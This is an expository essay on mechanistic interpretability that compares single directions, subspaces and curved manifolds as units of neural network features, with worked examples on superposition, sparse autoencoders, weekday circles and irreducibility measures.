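# Directions, subspaces and manifolds as the basic unit of neural network interpretability, and what each means for monosemanticity

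## What monosemanticity meant when features were single directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities a neural network computes from its input and how those quantities produce its output. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people choose the procedure that trains a network but not what it learns. To find out what it has learned, researchers try to break its internal state into parts that each mean one thing, so they have to decide what kind of part to look for. For several years they usually looked for single directions, and the word "monosemantic" (having one meaning) got its technical sense under that assumption. Later work has also proposed planes and curved surfaces.

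A neural network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has one such list for each token at each layer. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. That space is the layer's activation space, and the point is the token's activation. In some layers, each axis of the space corresponds to a neuron, a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

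### From neurons to directions

Some neurons in image models, such as the ones that detect curves, come close to the obvious hope of one concept per neuron, but many others don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The mixing can be much more extensive. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained a language model whose neurons are interpretable by design, distilled part of it into an ordinary dense network, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones.

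A direction is a vector of length one in activation space, and its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the direction is present. Directions are more general than neurons, since a neuron is the special case where the direction runs along an axis. Early work on word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, had already found meaningful directions that were not axes. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In some layers, the axes have no special status. If no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, one can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes.

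Neurons can still be useful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. This shows how few neurons the task needs, but doesn't establish whether each neuron has a single meaning.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for why networks mix concepts in their neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use superposition when trained on suitable data.

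The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so three features have to share. If they matter equally and occur equally often, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- $w_1 = (1, 0)$
- $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$
- $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5 instead of zero. This error is called interference. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, removes this kind of error by replacing negative numbers with zero.

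| Features present | Activation | Readings along $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and it recovers none. The triangle therefore works well only if the features are rare. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, so the overlap almost never causes errors. If each is present on half of inputs, that share drops to 43% and the triangle works poorly.

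Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions, and it stored more of them when they were absent more often. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon interfere positively, which ReLU alone does not remove, so the network learned a small negative offset that cuts off weak readings. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks.

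Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, so many more features can share the space with little interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many fit. Suppose at most $k$ features are present at once, each with strength at most 1, and every pair of directions has a dot product smaller in size than $\epsilon/k$. The false signal on any one reading is then at most $k \times \epsilon/k = \epsilon$. Random directions meet this condition once the number of dimensions is around $k^2 \log m$, where $m$ is the number of features and the constant depends on $\epsilon$. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The $k^2$ is close to unavoidable if the network reads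 its features with dot products, so doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores its features this way, someone studying it sees only the activations and has to recover both the directions and the strengths. Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training networks without superposition, but gave up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one was active at a time. To explain why, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that token correctly but has a three-way guess for the rest, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always has a two-way guess, and the loss is $\ln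 2 \approx 0.69$. Training language models to minimise cross-entropy loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

So they left the network alone and analysed its activations afterwards with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

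$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, takes one reading per dictionary entry using the rows of $W_e$, adds a second offset $b_e$, and sets negative results to zero. The outcome $f$ is a list of non-negative strengths called the code. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by its dictionary direction (a column of $W_d$, with length one), adds up the results and puts the offset back. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small on average:

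$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes the code towards having few non-zero entries.

The triangle can serve as a small dictionary, with its three directions as both the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$. In this example, $b_d = (0.2, 0.5)$, every entry of $b_e$ is −0.05, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Subtracting $b_d$ from the activation $x = (1.2, 0.5)$ leaves $(1, 0)$. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and adding $b_e$ changes them to 0.95, −0.55 and −0.55. ReLU turns these into the code $(0.95, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $0.95 \times (1, 0) + (0.2, 0.5) = (1.15, 0.5)$, which differs from the original by 0.05 along the first axis. The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, so the loss is 0.0975. A perfect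 reconstruction with the code $(1, 0, 0)$ would have a loss of 0.1, so the penalty favors a slight undershoot.

More importantly, the penalty is needed to choose between codes that rebuild the same activation. The three directions of the triangle sum to zero, so the code $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ rebuilds the activation exactly, as do infinitely many others. Reconstruction error is the same whether only the first feature is present or all three are present in these amounts, but the penalty is higher for the second code, at 0.25. Every dictionary with more entries than dimensions has this ambiguity, and the assumption that features are sparse resolves it.

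Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 directions most closely.

### One direction, one meaning

By the practical standard used in 2023, an entry in that dictionary was monosemantic if a person could describe the inputs on which the direction was active, the description held up on varied text, and the direction's effect on the model's output fit the description. For a handful of directions, the paper tried to show that each was active almost only in its supposed context, was active in most of that context, and changed the output in a fitting way. It also tried to show that no single neuron did the same job, and that a dictionary for a second network, trained from a different random start, contained a similar direction.

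The first two requirements, specificity and sensitivity, are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, defines them as conditional probabilities. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present given that the direction fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the direction fires given that the concept is present. Elsewhere in machine learning, these are called precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because a polysemantic unit fires for unrelated things, so a direction that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic.

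Their Arabic-script direction shows both. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. That share rises to 98% where the direction is strongly active and falls to 25% where its activity is weakest. Its sensitivity is less consistent. It is inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different direction specific to Arabic script is active instead. The definition leaves it to whoever writes the description to decide whether "Arabic script" is one concept or several. The division of Arabic script between two directions is also an early sign of feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

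Later tests found the same gap on a larger scale. Anthropic had a language model rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts such as brain science and transit infrastructure, then checked the dictionary directions it had earlier presented as representing those concepts. The directions usually did not fire, even on snippets plainly about the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directions without using written descriptions of them. They showed a language model texts that activate a direction, asked it for similar ones, and counted how often the direction fired on the new texts. Of 1,347 directions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, only 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. But the test excluded rare directions and those that needed a long context,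 which may well be the harder cases.

Monosemanticity in this sense is also a property of individual directions, so a dictionary can score well on average even if its most important directions are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that in dictionaries with thousands of directions, the ten most frequently active ones typically supply about 8% of the total activity on an input. They also found that the directions that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

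### Two claims in one hypothesis

This view rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a version in which the activation for any input $t$ is $A z(t)$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $z(t)$ is a list of non-negative strengths, only a few of which are above zero. Each column of $A$ is the direction of one feature. The strengths can depend on the input in any way, however complicated, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

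Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that this narrow form of the hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, so the network records each feature only as a strength along a single line. The second is that features add up, so an activation is the sum of the contributions of the few features present. Either claim could hold without the other. A network might record the day of the week as a position in a plane, which takes two numbers, and still add that position to everything else it represents. Or it might give every concept its own line but combine two concepts into something other than their sum. Chris Olah, who helped formulate the original hypothesis, later kept only the claim about addition in his definition of a linear representation.

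A sparse autoencoder cannot settle whether a network's features are single directions, because its design assumes that they are and that they add together. Its decoder reconstructs activations by summing single directions, so it returns single directions whatever form the network's features take.

In 2023 this seemed a minor worry compared with what the method appeared to offer. If every feature was one direction and every direction had one meaning, then the entries of a good enough dictionary were the features, and researchers could count them. Reading the entries' descriptions would show everything the model represents. This is why Elhage and colleagues had hoped such a list could support claims about what a model will never do.

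## Three candidate units and how they are related

If features add up but need not be one-dimensional, an activation is a sum of terms, each of which could be a point on a ray, anywhere in a subspace such as a plane, or on a curve or curved surface inside a subspace.

### The definitions

If the unit is a direction, the activation for an input $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i$$

This is the formula $Az(t)$ from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, written column by column, where the unit vector $v_i$ is a column of $A$ and $f_i(t)$ is its strength. For every input, feature $i$ contributes a point on the ray from zero along $v_i$. Any two directions should be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the absolute value of their dot product is at most some small number $\delta$.

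A feature's "direction" can mean either the vector that the feature adds to the activation or the vector that reads the feature out through a dot product, a distinction Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) and feature B adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading with (1, 0) gives 1 for A but also 0.6 for B, while reading with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The definitions of all three units concern the vector that a feature adds.

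Engels and colleagues let each feature have several numbers instead of one:

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is a list of $k_i$ numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix with $k_i$ columns, so the feature can contribute any point in the subspace spanned by the columns. The near-orthogonality condition now applies to subspaces, so no unit vector in one may have a dot product larger than $\delta$ with a unit vector in another. Engels and colleagues also require each feature to be irreducible, which means that no rotation splits it into independent parts or parts that do not occur together.

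Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, restrict where in its subspace a feature can be. Leaving out the map that places each surface in activation space, their "additive mixture of manifolds" is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in M_i$$

where $M_i$ is a smooth, low-dimensional surface or curve and $S$ is the small set of features present in the input. Each of these features contributes exactly one point of its manifold.

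A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. This can be smaller than the dimension of the flat space that the manifold spans. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it, but it spans a two-dimensional plane. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two and spans three dimensions. Superposition depends on the dimension of the spanned space. In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, it arises when the dimensions spanned by each manifold add up to more than the dimension of the activation space.

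The definitions nest. If each manifold is a flat piece of its subspace, the manifold formula turns into the subspace formula. If each subspace also has only one dimension and the strengths cannot be negative, then $V_i$ is a single column $v_i$ and the sum is back to directions. (Bhalla and colleagues require their manifolds to be bounded, so strictly speaking the special cases are a patch of a plane and a segment of a ray. For activations of limited size this makes no difference.)

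Directions span every subspace, and every manifold lies in some subspace, so a sum of directions can reproduce any activation that a subspace or manifold can. Subspaces and manifolds differ in how much they rule out. A plane treats two coordinates as one feature, and a circle in that plane also excludes almost every combination of the two. Engels and colleagues accordingly describe their hypothesis as a stricter version of the one-dimensional hypothesis.

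### Weekdays as directions, a plane and a circle

Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, day number $\alpha$, counting Monday as 0, has coordinates $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
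| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

The dot product of two days is 0.62 if they are one day apart, −0.22 if two apart and −0.90 if three apart, so the seven day directions are far from orthogonal. The plane they share can still be nearly orthogonal to the subspaces of all other features.

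Suppose the weekday part of an activation is (1.25, 1.56), which is Tuesday at strength 2. Each unit gives a different record of it:

| Unit | Record | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Which day it is, and how strongly | The order of the days |
| One plane | (1.25, 1.56) | The exact position, as one feature | Which positions stand for days |
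| One circle | 51.4° | The day's place in a cycle, including times between days | The strength |

The dot products between the seven vectors give the order of the days, but listing the vectors as seven separate features leaves out how they are related.

The same point can also be interpreted differently depending on the unit. The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle is (0.22, 0.97). With seven directions as the units, this is Tuesday and Wednesday together, each at strength 0.55. With the circle as the unit, it is a single value, such as the midnight between them. A text that mentions both days at full strength would give (0.40, 1.76), at the same angle but 1.8 times as far from zero. If all seven days are present at full strength, they cancel out, just as the three directions of the triangle did. A circle therefore suits values that exclude each other, and the manifold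 definition assumes that they do, because it allows each feature only one point at a time.

### Addition and scaling

Elhage and colleagues promised an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022 but never published it. Chris Olah took up the subject two years later, in notes that Anthropic published, and asked which manifolds a linear representation allows. He calls a representation linear if it meets two conditions:

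- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their contributions add up.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature more or less intense multiplies its contribution by a number.

Addition works if each manifold is almost orthogonal to the others, though Olah notes that this isn't strictly necessary. Scaling restricts the shape of the manifold itself. If the point $p$ is Tuesday at full intensity, then $0.5p$ is Tuesday at half intensity, and as the intensity falls to zero, the point moves along a straight ray to the origin. Every other point does the same, so the whole manifold shrinks to the origin along rays, or to a different point if there is a constant offset. Two values cannot share a ray, so any change of meaning requires a change of angle. If $p$ were Tuesday and $2p$ were Wednesday, then $2p$ would also have to be a more intense Tuesday.

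When intensity is included, the weekday feature is the set of points $s(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for all angles $\theta$ and all strengths $s \geq 0$, which fills the plane. The activations that Engels and colleagues recovered formed a shape closer to a cone in three dimensions, because a further direction also tracked intensity. To test how Mistral 7B uses the angle, they replaced its weekday position with points at 100 different angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre while the model answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They concluded that the model determines the day from the angle, as the scaling condition requires.

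Some quantities do not meet this condition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that encode whether something is present from features that encode a value, such as a map coordinate. They trained a small network to determine the relative positions of pairs of US cities. A linear readout of the network's internal state explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities left out of the readout's fit. The network also relied on these coordinates. Keeping only the two-dimensional subspace that held them reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only that subspace reduced it to 22%.

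If a network represents a city's longitude as a position along a line, doubling that position changes the longitude rather than making it more intense. With one more dimension, the network can represent both value and intensity. It can store longitude $z$ at intensity $s$ as $s(1, z)$, where the ratio of the second number to the first gives the longitude and the overall scale $s$ gives the intensity.

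Because each ray has a fixed meaning, Olah describes a manifold as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. This explains why methods that use single directions can succeed even where the feature is multidimensional. A linear probe, which detects a property by taking a dot product with the activation, needs only one direction to detect Tuesday, and pushing the model towards Tuesday requires adding only one vector. But no ray is privileged. English has a word for the ray at 51.4 degrees and none for the ray at 60 degrees, but the circle itself is the same at both angles. Counting each ray as a feature would therefore give infinitely many features.

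For Olah, continuity would be a reason to treat the weekdays as one feature rather than seven that happen to lie in a plane. The days on their own sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence that the space between the days has a meaning. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next.

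### Why a subspace has no preferred axes

To write down a point in a plane, one has to choose two axes, but the choice is arbitrary. Let $R$ be any rotation within the subspace. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$V f = (V R^\top)(R f)$$

Replacing $V$ with $VR^\top$ and $f$ with $Rf$ changes the columns and the coordinates but not the subspace or the activation. For example, rotating the weekday axes by 51.4 degrees gives Tuesday the coordinates (1, 0) and Monday (0.62, −0.78). Neither pair of axes is more correct, and a single axis has no meaning of its own.

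Yao and colleagues build this into their definition of a $k$-dimensional feature as a point of the Grassmannian, the space in which each point is an entire $k$-dimensional subspace, so there are no axes to choose. They also point out that a penalty on the size of each coordinate, like the one in a sparse autoencoder, removes nearly all of the freedom to choose axes, leaving only the freedom to reorder them or flip their signs. The penalty will therefore pick out particular axes even if the network has no preferred axes.

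In the weekday plane, it would have very little basis for doing so. The absolute values of both coordinates, summed over all seven days, total between 8.88 and 8.93 at every angle of the axes, so the best choice of axes is less than 1% better than the worst.

### Why the values of a concept might lie on a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between every two. For days of the week, the distance could be the number of days between them, going the shorter way around the week. They write a feature's contribution as a non-negative strength, which indicates how present the feature is, times a unit vector, which indicates its value.

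They then assume that each value has its own unit vector and that this vector changes continuously with the value. The vectors for a cycle of values therefore form a loop, and those for a range with two ends form a curve with two ends. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors (their dot product, since each has length one) is a function $g(d^2)$ that depends only on the distance $d$ between the values and falls as $d$ grows.

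These assumptions tie distance along the manifold to distance between values. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Close to $d = 0$, the cosine similarity is about $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so the distance between the vectors is about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$. Every small step in value then has the same exchange rate into distance in activation space. Adding up the steps along a path gives the theorem of Modell and colleagues:

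$$\text{length on the manifold} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length in values}$$

Adjacent days on the weekday circle are $2\pi/7$ (about 0.90) radians apart. Along the circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in a straight line it is only 2.2 times as far. Straight-line distances therefore understate how far apart the days are.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. In OpenAI text embeddings of dates of the year, distance along the manifold had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Colours gave weaker support. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, the order was almost perfect but the distances did not fit, because the manifold stretched out the more recent years. They got a correlation of 0.99 by replacing each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, since GPT-2 came out in 2019. The log scale is plausible, but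 they chose it after the simple one failed. They also had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components (the directions of greatest variation) before a simple distance would fit. The results make it credible that distance on a manifold has meaning, but they don't establish which distance a model uses.

The same work shows that the weekday circle is a simplification. When Modell and colleagues scaled the activations from Mistral 7B to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, the loop did not lie flat. They suggest that the bending helps computation, because later layers read features largely through linear functions. On a flat circle, a linear function of the coordinates rises and falls once a week, so it cannot be high on Tuesday and Friday and low on all the other days. If the curve bends into more dimensions, a linear function can pick out more patterns.

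Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, look to the training text for the origin of the curves. They find that the strength of the association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these associations, each row is therefore roughly the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines.

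Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of the table for their whole vocabulary, so each month's coordinates are sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest waves have the largest amplitude and produce a circle, while faster waves add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve.

For the seven weekdays, the waves would be $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and $\cos 3\theta$ and $\sin 3\theta$, which span six dimensions. If the first pair dominates, the days form a circle. If all three pairs have the same amplitude, every day is equally far from every other, so the distances no longer reflect the order of the days. The amplitudes therefore determine where a model falls between a clean circle and seven unrelated points. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found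 that association falls off roughly exponentially with separation, which makes the slow waves dominate.

The predicted curves matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. Even after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is ambiguous). Other seasonal words, such as "ski", carry enough information about the time of year to restore the circle. The proofs cover only word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears. In large language models, a word's representation depends on its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

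However, a circle does not show which unit is right. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text, using only 1,000 dimensions. Each word was a separate feature with its own direction, and several months could be present at once. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because January appears in more texts with February and December than with August.

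By contrast, the network that judged the positions of cities arranged them like a map, although no two cities were correlated in its training data. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether an arrangement matches which features tend to occur together. If it does, it probably comes from separate features in superposition, whereas an arrangement that appears without such correlations probably means the network has learned to represent a value. Both explanations could apply to the same concept in a language model, and Prieto and colleagues leave separating them to future work.

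### Where the definitions may not fit

Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold of dimension one or more is continuous, with no gaps between neighbouring points. They adopt this definition as a working assumption, without claiming that real activations satisfy it or that networks follow their additive model. Continuity is hard to establish for the weekdays, for example, which form seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon. A circle fits these clusters, but so do many other curves, and phrases about early and late hours fill in only parts of the gaps.

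A more basic problem is that a network might not use any of these units. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single internal state, to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its vector. As a simplified example, the state for the sequence b, d, a might be

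$$e_b + 0.1\, e_d + 0.01\, e_a$$

where each $e$ is the vector of one token. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the corresponding term, which leaves $e_d$ as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

The state is still a sum, but it violates the scaling condition. Making the contribution of d ten times smaller moves d to the next position instead of making it less intense. All the positions also share the same token directions, so no direction, subspace or curve belongs to the second position alone.

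Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the state to swap one token for another. In networks with 64 dimensions, edits that assumed a size for each position worked 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position almost never worked, and those that assumed one for each pair of neighbouring tokens worked 1% of the time. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, the edits that assumed a subspace for each position always worked, but the size-based edits also worked 94% of the time. The main evidence that the small networks are different is therefore the failure of the subspace edits in them.

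The two smallest network sizes, with 48 and 64 dimensions, were the only ones in which the onion code was the sole solution. The code suits a task in which the network retrieves items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could learn something similar when they must store many features in few dimensions, but they did not test any transformers.

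## When a subspace or manifold stands for one thing

A direction is monosemantic if it is active for one concept only. The same test does not work for subspaces, because merging two subspaces gives another subspace. For example, a plane for the day of the week and a plane for the month together span a four-dimensional subspace that holds both concepts. Merging enough features gives the whole activation space, which is also a subspace and holds every concept the network represents at that layer. A requirement of one concept per subspace is therefore meaningless without a rule against merging.

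Experiments that swap activations have the same weakness. A researcher can copy a subspace's contents from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the model now gives the first prompt's answer. Engels and colleagues considered defining features this way, but the whole activation space always passes this test, because copying it replaces the entire original state. They could instead look for the smallest subspace that passes, but the result depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. They wanted a definition that applies to activations from ordinary text, without a task chosen in advance.

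### Irreducibility

The definition they settled on excludes merged features by asking whether a candidate splits. Let $f$ be the list of coordinates of a candidate feature. Rotate it by some $R$, shift it by some $c$, and divide the result into two shorter lists:

$$Rf + c = (a, b)$$

The feature is reducible if some choice of $R$ and $c$ makes at least one of two conditions true on the inputs where the feature is active:

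- **Separable:** $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The two parts are statistically independent.
- **Mixture:** $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. On a share $w$ of the inputs, $b$ is exactly zero and only $a$ varies. The points from the remaining inputs lie elsewhere.

The separable condition splits two merged concepts that appear in the same texts but have unrelated values, and the mixture condition splits two that appear in different texts. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, and dog breeds with one direction per breed as an example of a mixture.

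Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with a measure of degree. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a; b)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. The minimum matters because badly chosen axes can make independent quantities look dependent. Four equally common points at the corners of a square have independent coordinates along the sides, so the mutual information is zero, but turning the axes by 45 degrees raises it to one bit.

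The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c} P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

In a plane, this amounts to placing a straight strip to cover as many points as possible. The strip extends on either side of its centre line by $\epsilon$ times the points' root-mean-square distance from that line, and Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A high value means that the feature often stays on one line and leaves the other dimension unused.

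Three idealised planes show the possible outcomes:

| Distribution in the plane | $S$ | $M_{0.1}$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent, normally distributed coordinates | 0 bits | 0.08 | Separable |
| On the first axis 60% of the time, on the second 40% | 0.97 bits | about 0.6 | Mixture |
| Spread evenly around a circle | Very large | 0.22 | Irreducible |

For the normal distribution, the best strip runs through the centre and contains the 8% of points within 0.1 standard deviations of its centre line. In the 60/40 mixture, an example from the online reading notes *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a strip along the first axis contains the 60% of points on that axis. The two coordinates are strongly dependent, because knowing whether one is zero tells us whether the other is, which gives 0.97 bits of information. If we used the separability index alone, we would therefore mistake this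 mixture for a single feature.

On the circle, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated. The strip that covers the most points lies along the circle's edge, where the curve is nearly parallel to the strip, and it covers 22% of them. Engels and colleagues measured 2.68 bits and 0.18 on their own synthetic irreducible feature.

### The scores in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

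To find candidates in GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues grouped the about 25,000 dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by similarity. They rebuilt the activations using one cluster at a time and computed both indices on planes spanned by neighbouring principal components.

In the plane that shows the weekday circle, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475. *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports that most GPT-2 clusters scored below 0.2 on separability and above 0.4 on mixture. The weekdays thus stand out mainly because their coordinates are hard to separate. Their mixture index is lower than usual, but a single narrow strip still covers nearly half of the points, partly because the activations gather at the corners of a heptagon. If the seven days were exact points and equally common, a line through any two would cover 29% of the activations.

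Engels and colleagues plotted the months and the years of the twentieth century without printing their index values, but they ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M)$, averaged over the planes. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. A different way of combining the two indices put them at 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula. The researchers had picked out these three clusters by eye, after looking through about 500, and several clusters without an obvious interpretation ranked above the weekdays. The ranking therefore shows that the indices match human judgement on the clearest cases, but it's weaker evidence that a high score identifies a single concept.

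In Mistral 7B, they grouped a dictionary of 65,536 directions into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000 of them. They found the weekdays and months again, but no other feature that was both interpretable and clearly irreducible. This may be because their clustering is too weak, because most multidimensional features need more than two dimensions, or because there aren't many multidimensional features.

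### Swapping one day for another

Irreducibility describes how activations are distributed, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the feature. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 calendar arithmetic prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

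The experiment on the two larger models had four steps:

1. Take the activations at the token that names the day, and keep the five principal components with the most variation.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, with each day at its own angle.
3. Replace the day's position on the circle with the position of another day.
4. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the day can influence the answer.

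Engels and colleagues then compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that fits the substituted day, using 294 combinations of prompt and substitute for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the substituted day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

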